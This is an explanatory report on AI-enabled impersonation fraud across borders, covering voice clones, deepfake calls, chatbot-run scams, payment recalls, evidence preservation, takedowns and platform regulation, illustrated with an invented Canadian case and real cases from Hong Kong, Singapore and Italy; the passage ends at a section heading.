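# Attributing and prosecuting AI-enabled fraud and impersonation across borders

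## AI-enabled impersonation fraud and the steps of a cross-border case

In AI-enabled impersonation fraud, a fraudster poses as a real or invented person to obtain money or access, using AI-generated voice, images, video, text or documents. Generative AI makes impersonation easier and more convincing. A fraudster can use it to imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording, or to write persuasively in a language they do not know. Synthetic media is audio, images and video that AI has generated or altered, and a deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person.

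Much of this fraud crosses borders. The victim, the social network that carried the advertisement, the company that runs the AI model, the exchange that received the money and the fraudster may be in five different countries. Somebody has to stop the payment, get the impersonation removed, work out who ran it, obtain records from abroad, choose charges and bring a suspect to court. These steps overlap, and their timescales range from the minutes in which money can leave an account to the years an extradition can take.

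### The main forms

Criminals can clone a voice from only ten seconds of audio, according to INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), which takes the figure from the security company Group-IB. In a "distress" scam, the victim answers the phone and hears what seems to be a grandchild in trouble. Complainants reported more than $5 million in losses to such scams in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which tallies complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Criminals also clone a chief executive's voice to ask an employee for a wire transfer. This is a variant of business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or a supplier to divert a payment.

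Live face swaps do the same for video, using software to replace the caller's face with someone else's during the call. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* describes a case in which a firm's chief financial officer joined a video conference with what appeared to be senior executives and was told to send $25 million to a fraudulent project account. Authorities froze part of the money. FATF's account does not specify whether the faces were live or recorded beforehand, which matters to an investigator because a recording cannot answer questions. The FBI also describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, and whose lip movements and coughs on video do not match the audio. They mostly want access to the employer's network, which is why the definition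 above covers access as well as money.

Fake celebrity advertisements reach many people at once. In another FATF case, fraudsters forged a news broadcast in which well-known anchors reported on a fraudulent firm's stock market launch, and deepfakes of business and academic figures supported their report.

Romance and investment scams depend on long conversations, and scammers use AI mostly to write and translate them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) documents a Cambodian network whose members used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles and investment experts, and to keep up conversations with targets on WhatsApp and Telegram. An earlier case, in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), involved a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, where staff typed some prompts by hand and left other exchanges to an automated chatbot. The degree of automation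 varies widely, and in a case that newspapers call "AI fraud", people may have run the scam themselves and used AI only to translate.

Criminals use forged documents to deceive both victims and banks. The Cambodian network generated images of passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations to show victims. In a separate operation, also very likely from Cambodia, ChatGPT users posed as law firms, real attorneys and US authorities to charge bogus fees to people who had already lost money to fraud, as Robbie reported in *ChatGPT accounts posing as law firms and attorneys banned by OpenAI* (2026). FATF describes criminals merging a victim's details with a suspect's to create "hybrid" identities, which they use to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition.

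### One case in five countries

An invented case shows how these pieces fit together. Helen, a retired teacher in Canada, sees an advertisement on a social network owned by a US company. A newsreader she has watched for years appears to recommend an investment fund. She follows the link to a chat on the same company's messaging app, where an "adviser" writes to her every day. A chatbot run by a French AI provider generates his messages and the fund's official-looking licence. When Helen hesitates, she gets a phone call in the newsreader's voice. The fraud's operator, who works in a rented building in Cambodia, has cloned the voice on his own computer with an open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run without the developer's servers. Over three weeks Helen sends 60,000 Canadian dollars from her bank to an account at a crypto exchange in Singapore, and from there the money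 goes to a private wallet.

| Country | Who holds evidence | What they can see | What they can do on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Helen, her bank, the police | Her messages, the number that rang, the outgoing transfers | Try to recall the payment; open a case; arrest anyone involved who is in Canada |
| United States | The platform | The advertiser's account and payment details, login addresses, other people who clicked | Remove the advertisement and accounts; keep the records |
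| France | The AI provider | Prompts, replies, the forged licence, login addresses | Ban the account; warn other companies and the authorities |
| Singapore | The crypto exchange | The identity papers behind the account, deposits, the destination wallet | Freeze whatever is still in the account |
| Cambodia | The operator; potentially the local police | Phones, computers, staff, ledgers | The police can search, seize and arrest |

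The French company never learns whether Helen paid, and it has no trace of the voice clone. The exchange can see the payment but not the lies that led to it. The Cambodian police may never have heard of Helen, but only they can enter the building.

Real AI providers work with a similarly partial view. OpenAI began looking at the Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp. Its investigators concluded that the accounts very likely originated in Cambodia, probably in or around the city of Poipet. They judged from the scammers' messages that the operation may have dealt with hundreds of targets. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed technical indicators to other companies and to the authorities. It could not confirm that any victim had lost money, and its published report names no suspects. Sharing information between companies helps. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes an earlier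 cluster of accounts that matched activity Meta had found on its own platform, apparently from a new scam compound in Cambodia.

The exchange's records can lead further. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), Burns Koven told a US Senate committee that a single crypto payment can lead investigators to hundreds of other victims' payments, and in some cases to the compound where the scammers work. Her employer, Chainalysis, sells the tracing software, so her account is probably somewhat optimistic. A trail of payments also ends at a wallet, which investigators still have to connect to a person. Helen's case is, if anything, relatively simple. In the forged-broadcast case, FATF reports that the fraudsters used deepfakes and synthetic identities to register their wallets with a provider under foreign sanctions. They had bought their software from a foreign supplier and run it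 on infrastructure in a European jurisdiction outside the country concerned.

### Four levels of attribution

Attribution means establishing who is responsible. People use the word for four different findings, and each supports a different action.

The most limited finding is that the newsreader's video is synthetic, and perhaps that a particular program made it. This is enough for a takedown, because a platform can remove a fake endorsement without knowing who paid for it. It has little other use, since thousands of people may use the same program.

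Attribution to an account or operator means showing that the same person or team controls, for example, both the advertising account and the chatbot account, without necessarily identifying anyone by legal name. An AI provider can ban accounts on this basis, as OpenAI did in the Poipet case.

A conviction requires identifying a person, or in some legal systems a company, and proving that this defendant took part and meant to deceive. Many investigations stall at this step. INTERPOL (2026), in the press statement that accompanied its assessment, acknowledged that the leaders of scam centres (sites where organised groups run online fraud at scale) remain hard to identify because they hide behind intermediaries and shell companies. The workers who type the messages are easier to find, but they may be captives, so the person who wrote to Helen may also be a victim. By late 2025, INTERPOL had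 recorded people of nearly 80 nationalities among those trafficked into scam centres. In the accounts it banned, OpenAI found records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and conversations about apparent detention and escape attempts.

Attributing fraud to a state means claiming that its government directed the fraud or is otherwise responsible for it. Such a claim can support a diplomatic accusation or sanctions, but it does not by itself convict anyone. It also needs separate evidence, because the technical traces investigators use to link accounts rarely establish whether a government was responsible. For example, a login address in Cambodia is evidence about where the operator was, but it does not show that the Cambodian government was involved.

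### Why a state can outlaw the fraud but not arrest the fraudster

International law gives states broad room to apply their criminal law to conduct abroad that does harm at home, so Canada may make it a crime to defraud a person in Canada from anywhere in the world. Enforcement jurisdiction, the power to arrest, search or seize, is much narrower and normally stops at the border unless the other state consents. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in the *Lotus* case in 1927. A Canadian judge can therefore issue a valid warrant for the operator, but a Canadian officer who carried it out in Cambodia without permission would violate Cambodian sovereignty and could face charges there.

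States deal with this by asking one another for help. Mutual legal assistance (MLA) is the formal process by which one state asks another to gather evidence or freeze assets for a criminal case. Canada might use it to obtain the chat logs from France and the account file from Singapore, under treaties that set the conditions. Extradition is the formal surrender of a suspect for trial or punishment, which Canada would have to request from Cambodia. FATF's *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2026) says that authorities must work within legal, procedural and jurisdictional limits while criminals act in real time.

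Extradition usually requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime in both the requesting and the requested state. Some MLA requests require it too. Ordinary fraud seldom raises a problem because nearly every legal system punishes it, but an offence defined by the use of AI might. FATF mentions one jurisdiction that is considering whether to treat the use of AI tools as a distinct form of criminality. A request based only on such an offence could fail in a country that has no equivalent, even though that country would have granted a request for ordinary fraud. Prosecutors therefore often do not need to prove that a voice was cloned, and a conviction may leave that question open.

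### How much fraud there is, and how much of it uses AI

Estimates of fraud are rough, especially estimates of how much of it involves AI. FATF reports that 156 jurisdictions, about 90 per cent of those it had assessed, identify fraud as a major money-laundering risk. It says total losses are impossible to quantify but reach at least tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States alone. Its paper names AI and deepfakes among the causes of fraud's growth but does not count AI cases.

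INTERPOL's global total for 2025, $442 billion, comes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and covers all fraud, with or without AI. INTERPOL's best-known claim about AI is that AI-enabled schemes are an estimated 4.5 times more profitable than others. That estimate comes from Chainalysis and, as Burns Koven explains, compares average takings per operation, which were $3.2 million for scams with links to AI vendors and $719,000 for the rest.

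The 4.5 figure is weak evidence about profit because it compares revenue, with no costs subtracted. The "AI" group contains only scams whose crypto payments to AI vendors, often Chinese sellers on Telegram, are visible on a blockchain. An operation that paid for a chatbot by credit card would be counted in the comparison group. Large operations also presumably buy more tools of every kind. The same testimony puts scams that use phishing kits (ready-made packages for building fake websites) at 688 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and it is hard to believe that the kits alone account for that difference. The 4.5 figure describes the scams that buy AI from these vendors, without isolating what the AI adds.

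Only the FBI counts cases. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, and labelled 22,364 of them "AI Related", with losses of $893 million. That comes to 2.2 per cent of complaints and 4.3 per cent of losses, unevenly spread:

| Type of crime | All losses ($ million) | Losses with the AI label ($ million) | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 8,649 | 632 | 7.3% |
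| Business email compromise | 3,047 | 30 | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | 2,135 | 19 | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 929 | 19 | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 798 | 7 | 0.9% |
| Employment | 363 | 13 | 3.5% |

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. Nobody has to examine the recording or the video. The definition would include a man who lost his savings to a fictitious "AI trading robot", even if a person wrote the whole pitch, but not a woman who confided in a language model for months without suspecting that it was one.

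The FBI leans towards the second kind of error. It argues that the gap between $632 million in AI-labelled investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses shows that many victims do not realise how much AI was involved. That may well be true, but the gap does not show it, because the numbers would look the same if most of those scams had used no AI. The low share for government impersonation could likewise mean either that victims did not recognise the AI or that most of the scams did not use it.

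The figures also have two smaller problems. The FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend data yet. The AI rows for individual crime types add up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, well short of the totals.

Larger estimates have the same problems. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, and $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The federation seems to have applied a single multiplier for unreported crime. If so, its AI estimate is a scaled-up version of the losses the FBI labeled as AI-related.

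## Stopping the payment and preserving evidence

A bank can try to recall a payment without knowing whether the voice that prompted it was synthetic, so the first hours of an AI-enabled fraud case are much like those of any other fraud case. The money is also most likely to be recovered in those hours. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2026) says it is most likely to recover an international wire when the victim reports it within 72 hours. Some of the evidence disappears in less than 72 hours.

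### The first 72 hours

The victim should call the sending bank before anyone else and ask it to recall the transfer. The FBI advises asking at the same time for any indemnification documents, which typically protect the receiving bank if the recall proves unjustified. A cross-border payment often passes through intermediary banks, where the sending bank can still halt it. Swift, whose network carries payment messages between banks, runs a tracker for this purpose. When the sending bank submits a stop-and-recall request, the network blocks further processing and the tracker alerts the intermediary holding the payment. Once the money reaches the recipient's account, the sending bank can only request its return. The receiving bank may need the account holder's consent, which a fraudster will not give, or an order from local authorities.

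A police report should follow immediately, because the international channels take requests only from law enforcement. Investigators can also get answers from banks when private callers cannot. In August 2025 a group of US home buyers wired more than $449,000 to someone posing as their attorneys. They told their bank, and their real attorneys called the receiving bank without success. After the buyers filed a complaint with the FBI, its recovery team contacted that bank, which confirmed that it had the full amount on hold.

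Police then alert the country that received the money. If the victim paid in cryptocurrency, police also ask the exchange to freeze the funds. They should send preservation requests to the social networks, phone companies and AI providers involved without waiting until the money is safe. A preservation request is a demand that a company keep specified data until a legal order to disclose it arrives.

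All this depends on the victim knowing about the fraud. Helen, the retired teacher in the invented case, paid over three weeks, so her bank probably could no longer recall her early transfers by the time she suspected anything. Late discovery is common in investment scams. Of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud whom the FBI contacted in 2025, 78 per cent did not yet know that they were being scammed.

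### How the police channels work

The FBI's Recovery Asset Team handles transfers within the United States through a procedure called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the team checks that a complaint meets its criteria, then sends the transaction details to a known contact at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze. If the money has moved to a second account, the team can pursue it there. For transfers abroad, the team works with FinCEN and with FBI officers posted overseas.

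Victims cannot apply directly to FinCEN's Rapid Response Program. A US law enforcement agency refers the case, and FinCEN passes the details to the receiving country's financial intelligence unit, the counterpart agency that collects reports of suspicious transactions. FinCEN has no power over foreign banks, so it can only encourage that country to use its own powers.

INTERPOL's Global Rapid Intervention of Payments, or I-GRIP, does the same job between police forces. INTERPOL's *Financial crime initiatives* describes the pilot version, which let member countries ask one another to trace, intercept or provisionally freeze criminal proceeds. The country receiving a request still needs the power under its own law to freeze the money. The Government of Gibraltar, for instance, uses I-GRIP alongside its financial intelligence unit's power to suspend transactions.

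The FBI team handled 3,900 incidents in 2025, involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, and banks froze $679 million of it, or 58 per cent. That rate makes the system look more effective than it is, because the team handled only about four in every thousand complaints, and its incidents averaged nearly $300,000 each, against about $20,700 for complaints in general. The amount frozen was about 3 per cent of all losses reported to the FBI that year. Only 326 of the incidents were international, and the FBI gives no separate success rate for them.

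FinCEN's figures are the closest available to an international rate. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN received reports of $362.6 million in stolen funds, and its foreign partners froze half. Victims got back $95.5 million within the year, about 26 per cent of what they had reported. They may get back more, since returning frozen money lawfully can take a long time. But the share of frozen money returned is not much higher over the long run. Since 2015, partners have frozen $1.76 billion and victims have received $991 million. The FBI and FinCEN figures probably overlap, because the FBI sends international cases to FinCEN.

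I-GRIP has no public success rate. INTERPOL credited it with intercepting more than $200 million in roughly its first year but did not say how much countries had tried to stop. Finextra's *Sibos* reported that an INTERPOL officer at a banking conference could not release usage statistics.

### Arup, Singapore and Milan

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from its UK-based chief financial officer. He was suspicious until he joined a video conference and saw what looked like colleagues. He then made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week, according to the South China Morning Post. They totalled HK$200 million ($25.6 million). He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) dates the police report to 29 January.

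All five accounts were in Hong Kong, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024. While the money stayed there, local police could have pursued it without foreign help, so the delay did more harm at this stage than the border. Police believed the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public clips of the executive. Nobody on the call could respond to the employee, and the fraudsters soon ended it on a pretext and went back to instant messages.

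Arup confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the fraudsters used fake voices and images. Police had made no arrests when Dezeen covered the company's statement that spring, and they were still investigating in June. They do not appear to have announced any arrests or recovery of money since.

The Singapore case moved much faster. On 24 March 2025 a fraudster posing as a multinational's chief financial officer contacted its finance director on WhatsApp. The next day the director joined a Zoom call with deepfakes of the chief executive and others, and on 26 March he sent more than $499,000 from the company's HSBC account to another company's account in Singapore. The fraudsters forwarded $494,000 of it to Hong Kong. On 27 March they asked for another $1.4 million, which made the director suspicious, and he called HSBC.

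HSBC alerted Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre, which contacted its Hong Kong counterpart. By 28 March, the Hong Kong centre had withheld all the money that had reached Hong Kong, and Singapore police had seized the remaining $5,000 or so (Singapore Police Force, *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam*, 2025). The Singapore officers already knew whom to contact because both centres belong to FRONTIER+, a coalition of anti-scam centres formed in October 2024.

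In Italy, fraudsters used a clone of Defence Minister Guido Crosetto's voice to ask wealthy business people for money, supposedly to ransom journalists held in the Middle East. Their targets included Giorgio Armani and the Beretta family. Investigators confirmed payment by only one target, the oil businessman Massimo Moratti. He sent two transfers of just over €470,000 each, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*, although the news agency ANSA (2025) puts the total at €980,000.

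By 12 February 2025, about a week after he paid, Milan prosecutors had blocked the money in the Netherlands through Italian-Dutch judicial cooperation (LaPresse, 2025). By 20 February it was being returned to him. The accounts led investigators to two Dutch nationals, one with a record for serious offences, according to an earlier ANSA report (2025). Prosecutors placed both under investigation for criminal association and impersonation but were still looking for the organisers. No conviction appears to have followed.

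| | Arup, Hong Kong | Finance director, Singapore | Moratti, Milan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours elapsed | Roughly 170 to 340, from first transfer to police report | 24 to 72, from payment to freeze | At most about 240, from payment to freeze |
| Money moved | $25.6 million | $499,000 | €940,000 to €980,000 |
| Money recovered | None announced | All withheld or seized | All blocked, then on its way back |
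| Evidence of AI use | Police findings; company confirmation | Police statement | Investigators' account in the press |
| Last known status | Open, June 2024 | Open, 7 April 2025 | Two suspects, organisers unidentified, February 2025 |

The hours are estimates from calendar dates, because none of the published accounts includes clock times. They fit FinCEN's warning about delay only loosely. Moratti's money may have sat in the Netherlands for a week. INTERPOL's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam* describes a supplier-email fraud, with no reported use of AI, in which a Singapore firm took four days to notice that it had sent $42.3 million to a false account in Timor-Leste. Police still recovered more than $40 million through I-GRIP. Recovery seems to depend on whether the fraudsters have emptied the receiving account, and delay matters because it gives them time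 to do so.

Police forces also tend to publicise their successes. The Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Leading To The Recovery Of More Than Sgd 300,000* (2025) describes a full recovery from the United Arab Emirates, and the Singapore Police Force (2026) announced another with help from Dubai and Oman. Such cases show that the channels can work, but they are weak evidence of how often the channels succeed.

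In a larger Italian case, about €95 million left the private bank Fideuram for accounts abroad in February 2026, after a WhatsApp message in the name of its parent company's chief executive and a call that reportedly used an AI clone of a well-known lawyer's voice. About €36 million was still missing in late September, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026).

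### How the money outruns a recall

Instant payments leave a bank no time to stop a transfer in transit. EU rules, for example, require euro-area banks to deliver an instant transfer within ten seconds. After that, the sending bank depends on the receiving bank's cooperation.

Fraudsters use mule accounts, which belong to other people or shell companies, to receive the money and pass it on. The Hong Kong government says that most fraud cases in the city involve mule accounts. Each transfer puts another bank, and perhaps another country, between the victim and the money. In April 2026 a Singapore chief executive moved $36.3 million into two local accounts over five days, on the instructions of a caller posing as the group's chairman. Fintech News Singapore reported that police could seize only $9.7 million because about $26.5 million had already gone to Hong Kong. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed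 as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (2026) also covers the case, which may not have involved AI.

A mule may not know that their account is being used for fraud. In March 2025 the FBI team froze an account that had received $1.3 million from an elderly home buyer in Missouri. The account's owner was the victim of another scam and had instructions to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer, and the city's bank recalled it.

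Stablecoins are crypto tokens whose issuers tie their value to an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Payments in them are harder to stop because there is no bank between two private wallets to receive the victim's recall request. An exchange can freeze tokens that have not yet left it, and Tether and Circle, which issue the largest stablecoins, can freeze tokens at a particular address. But a fraudster can escape the issuers' control by swapping the tokens for bitcoin, which has no issuer. Investigators can often still trace the money on the public ledger, even when they cannot stop it.

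This leaves a large gap in the payment-stop system. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, more than half, of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. In Hong Kong's largest fraud of the first nine months of that year, fraudsters used a deepfake of the victim's acquaintance to redirect HK$145 million in virtual assets, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine*.

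### What disappears first

The synthetic voice or face is often the first evidence to be lost. Phones do not normally record calls, and on a video call the fraudster may be the host and control any recording. Nobody can later test whether the voice was a clone unless the victim or the employer's system recorded the call.

Chat messages are the next evidence to preserve. WhatsApp does not keep messages on its servers once it has delivered them, so they survive only on phones and in backups. A sender can delete WhatsApp messages from the victim's phone for a little over two days after sending them. In a private Telegram chat, the sender can do this at any time. The victim's device also loses data through ordinary use, and a well-meant factory reset destroys logs, fake trading apps and traces of remote-access software.

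Companies keep other records for very different periods:

| Record | Holder | Typical life |
|---|---|---|
| Customer behind an internet address | Internet provider | About a week at some European providers; much longer elsewhere |
| Prompts and replies | AI provider | Often about 30 days after the user deletes them |
| Login history | Social network or messaging service | Varies by company and country |
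| Call billing records | Phone company | At least 18 months for US toll calls; varies elsewhere |
| Customer and payment records | Bank or regulated exchange | At least five years under FATF's standards |

The 30-day figure comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer policies in 2025, which made exceptions for legal and safety reasons. If the fraudster runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no provider log.

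A preservation request stops routine deletion. In the United States, a provider must keep the data it already holds for 90 days when a government agency asks, and the agency can renew the request for another 90. Canadian police can require preservation for 21 days when the offence is Canadian, after which they need a judge's order. Under the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, one member state can ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days while the requesting state prepares a formal request, and contact points in each country take such requests around the clock. The conduct generally does not have to be a crime in both countries (dual criminality) at this stage, although some states reserve the right to require it. The provider does not hand over the data until it receives a separate legal order, often from a foreign court.

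A preservation request has to identify an account, so AI providers are the hardest to reach in time. Helen can give police the adviser's profile and phone number, but she can't see the name of the French company whose chatbot wrote to her. Police may identify the company only from the platform's records or the operator's devices, months after the prompts have been deleted.

### What a victim should copy

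FinCEN requires the names and numbers of the sending and receiving accounts, the banks and the countries of their branches, the date, amount and currency, and a summary of the fraud. It also welcomes the payment's Swift reference, the fraudster's usernames and false credentials, wallet addresses and transaction identifiers. The victim should export whole conversations with their attachments, because a screenshot doesn't preserve the underlying files. The victim should also save web addresses with exact times and the time zone. Many customers may share one internet address, so a login time that is an hour off can lead investigators to the wrong person. Notes about a call are most useful if the victim writes them the same day. The victim should do all this before anyone reports the profile for removal.

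FinCEN also asks for file hashes. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one pixel of an image file produces a completely different string, so a matching hash shows that a copy has not changed since someone calculated the first one. The match does not show that an image or video is genuine, or who made it. Investigators can also use hashes to find the same forged passport image in other cases, but only if the files are identical. Messaging apps often compress images and video, which changes the hash.

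The custody record lists information that a hash does not contain: who collected each item, when and from which device, where they stored it, and everyone who has handled it since. Helen's could be a dated page listing her phone, the exported chat and its hash, and the officer who took them. She should keep the phone and the original files untouched and give analysts a copy.

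## Having the impersonation taken down

Once Helen has saved her copies, she or the police can ask companies to remove the impersonation. In a takedown, the service that hosts a post, advertisement, profile, website or app removes it. Helen's case needs several takedowns because the newsreader's advertisement, the page that posted it and the adviser's chat account are separate items, even though one company runs all three services. If the fund also has a website, she or the police will probably need to contact a domain registrar and a hosting company too. Takedowns don't get Helen's money back, but they can stop other people from seeing the advertisement.

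### Where to complain and what happens next

Most social networks let anybody report a profile. They generally give more weight to a report from the person whose name or face the profile uses, and they may ask that person for an identity document. Helen can report the advertisement as a scam, but the newsreader is better placed to report the page as an impersonation. In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets anybody send a platform a notice about illegal content. The sender gives the exact web address, a name and email address, an explanation of why the content is illegal, and a statement of good faith. The platform must decide in a timely way, but the law sets no fixed deadline.

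Platforms can take weeks to act on a report of impersonation. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces articles that Reuters published after obtaining internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. One describes a Canadian air force recruiter whose hijacked Facebook account began promoting crypto investments under her name. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports about it. The account stayed up for over a month, and at least five of her military colleagues lost money, one of them C$40,000. Reuters does not mention any use of AI in the case. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of them.

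Advertisements go through automated review before they run, so a complaint usually concerns one that has already passed. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud, and it charged likely fraudsters below that threshold more for their advertisements. A small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders could collect more than 500. Advertisements bought through Meta's main Chinese agencies stayed up while a person checked the software's decision, which could take days.

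Proving that an advertisement is deceptive may not get it removed either, because platforms judge advertisements against their own rules. Singapore police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23 per cent broke its policies. Staff also found $250,000 of crypto scam advertisements from an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies would not flag the account. Meta says it removed those advertisements for other reasons.

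The company that runs an encrypted messaging app cannot read a conversation unless a participant sends it in. When Helen reports the adviser on WhatsApp, the app forwards the last few messages he sent her, and the company decides whether to ban his account. The newsreader cannot report a private chat she has never seen. A ban leaves the messages on Helen's phone, but the operator can start again with another number. States can sometimes act against a public channel themselves. The US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announced the seizure of a Telegram channel and 503 scam websites.

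A domain registrar sells a website's name but usually does not host its pages. It can suspend the name so that browsers no longer find the site, but the pages stay on the hosting company's server. Anyone can complain to the registrar, and the complaint should include the full address, screenshots and an explanation of the deception. Since April 2024, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, has contractually required registrars of generic domains such as .com to act promptly on good evidence of phishing, malware and a few other technical abuses. A site that imitates a bank's login page qualifies. A fake investment fund that persuades people to send money may not, and the registrar may want a court order or a regulator's warning first. A trademark owner can instead ask an arbitration panel to transfer the name, which typically takes about two months.

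### How platforms find copies

Removing one advertisement does little if the same video is running from fifty other accounts. File hashes match only identical files, so platforms look for copies with perceptual hashes, which stay similar when two images look similar. PDQ, a system that Meta published in 2019, reduces an image to 256 ones and zeros. Software counts the positions at which two hashes differ, and a common setting treats 31 or fewer differences as a match. This catches resized or compressed copies. Heavier edits can defeat it, and a newly generated video of the same newsreader may not match.

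New versions of an advertisement are easy to make. When a Reuters reporter placed test advertisements promising a 10 per cent weekly return, Meta's AI tool offered ten variants, some with AI-generated people. The reporter declined them, and the original advertisements still reached more than 20,000 users.

Face recognition can deal with some of these variations, since a fake endorsement only works if viewers recognise the celebrity. Meta compares faces in suspicious advertisements with public figures' profile pictures. In testing, this more than doubled the volume of fraudulent celebrity advertisements that Meta detected and removed, according to PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis*. A match does not prove fraud, because the celebrity may have made a genuine advertisement. The method also works only for people Meta has enrolled, and it cannot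 help with an invented adviser.

### What the law requires of platforms

The duties differ widely, and some of the strictest have not started to apply:

| Law | Status | Duty concerning fraud | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Digital Services Act | Fully in force since February 2024 | Act on notices; the largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks | No fixed hours | 6% of worldwide turnover |
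| EU: Payment Services Regulation | Final vote due 14 December 2026 | Compensate banks for some refunds after ignoring a warning | Applies 21 months after entry into force | Liability for the refunds |
| UK: Online Safety Act | Illegal-content duties in force since March 2025; the duty on fraudulent advertising comes later | Reduce the risk of fraud; remove it once aware | "Swiftly" | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
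| Singapore: Online Criminal Harms Act | In force since February 2024 | Obey directions to remove content, restrict accounts or add safeguards | Set in each direction | S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day, for ignoring an order to add safeguards |
| Australia: Scams Prevention Framework | Law since February 2025; duties depend on the government designating each sector | Prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams | Detailed codes planned for 2027 | The highest of about A$53 million, three times the gain or 30% of turnover |
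| India: IT Rules | Shorter deadlines since February 2026 | Remove content on an official order, or when the person impersonated complains | 3 hours for an order; 2 hours for a complaint | Loss of immunity for users' content |
| US: federal law | No general duty to remove fraud | None specific to financial impersonation | None | None specific to failing to remove it |

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not apply to financial fraud, so it does not fill the gap in the last row. For example, it does not cover a deepfake of a newsreader recommending a fund. Another federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects platforms from most civil claims over what their users post.

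The most important test of the European law is a case against Meta that dates from April 2024. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, said Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, millions of which had drawn billions of views in the EU. Among other failings, it said, Meta had not properly assessed advertisements that use AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures. The Commission wants Meta to improve its reporting tools, use trained reviewers, exchange warning signs with banks and be able to identify who is behind each advertisement. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). The findings are preliminary, and Meta can reply before the Commission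 decides whether to fine it.

The possible fine is large enough to matter, since six per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion would be about $9.9 billion. According to Reuters, Meta had internally expected penalties of up to $1 billion, well below what it earned from the advertisements.

The EU's new payment rules would give platforms a financial reason to remove impersonation scams. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a bank must refund a customer who was tricked by someone posing as its employee, if the customer reports the fraud to the police and tells the bank. A platform that had been told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it is then liable to the bank that paid the refund. Banks would therefore have good reason to report scams to platforms and keep proof that they did.

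The Council of the EU adopted the rules by 27 votes to none on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved them on 1 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The rules will probably not apply before late 2028, given the 21-month delay that PwC Legal describes.

Even then, a bank would not owe this refund to a European victim in Helen's position, because her fraudster posed as a newsreader and an investment adviser. The bank would therefore have nothing to recover from the platform. Another part of the package fits her case better. Lewis Silkin's *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025) explains that large platforms and search engines will be able to carry advertisements for financial services only from companies that are authorised in the customer's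 country and have shown the platform their authorisation.

Felipe Romero-Moreno, a legal scholar, contrasts the EU's approach of managing systemic risk with the UK's demand for proactive detection, and argues in *The enforced technical mandate* that both should move from removing content afterwards to checking identity beforehand. The Commission's demands of Meta suggest that the EU is already moving that way. In Britain, the platforms' duty to tackle fraudulent paid advertising still depends on rules that Ofcom, the regulator, has not finished.

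Singapore can give platforms much more specific orders. In September 2025, its police ordered Meta to strengthen its safeguards, including by using face recognition, against scams that impersonate government office holders.

### Does checking advertisers' identities work?

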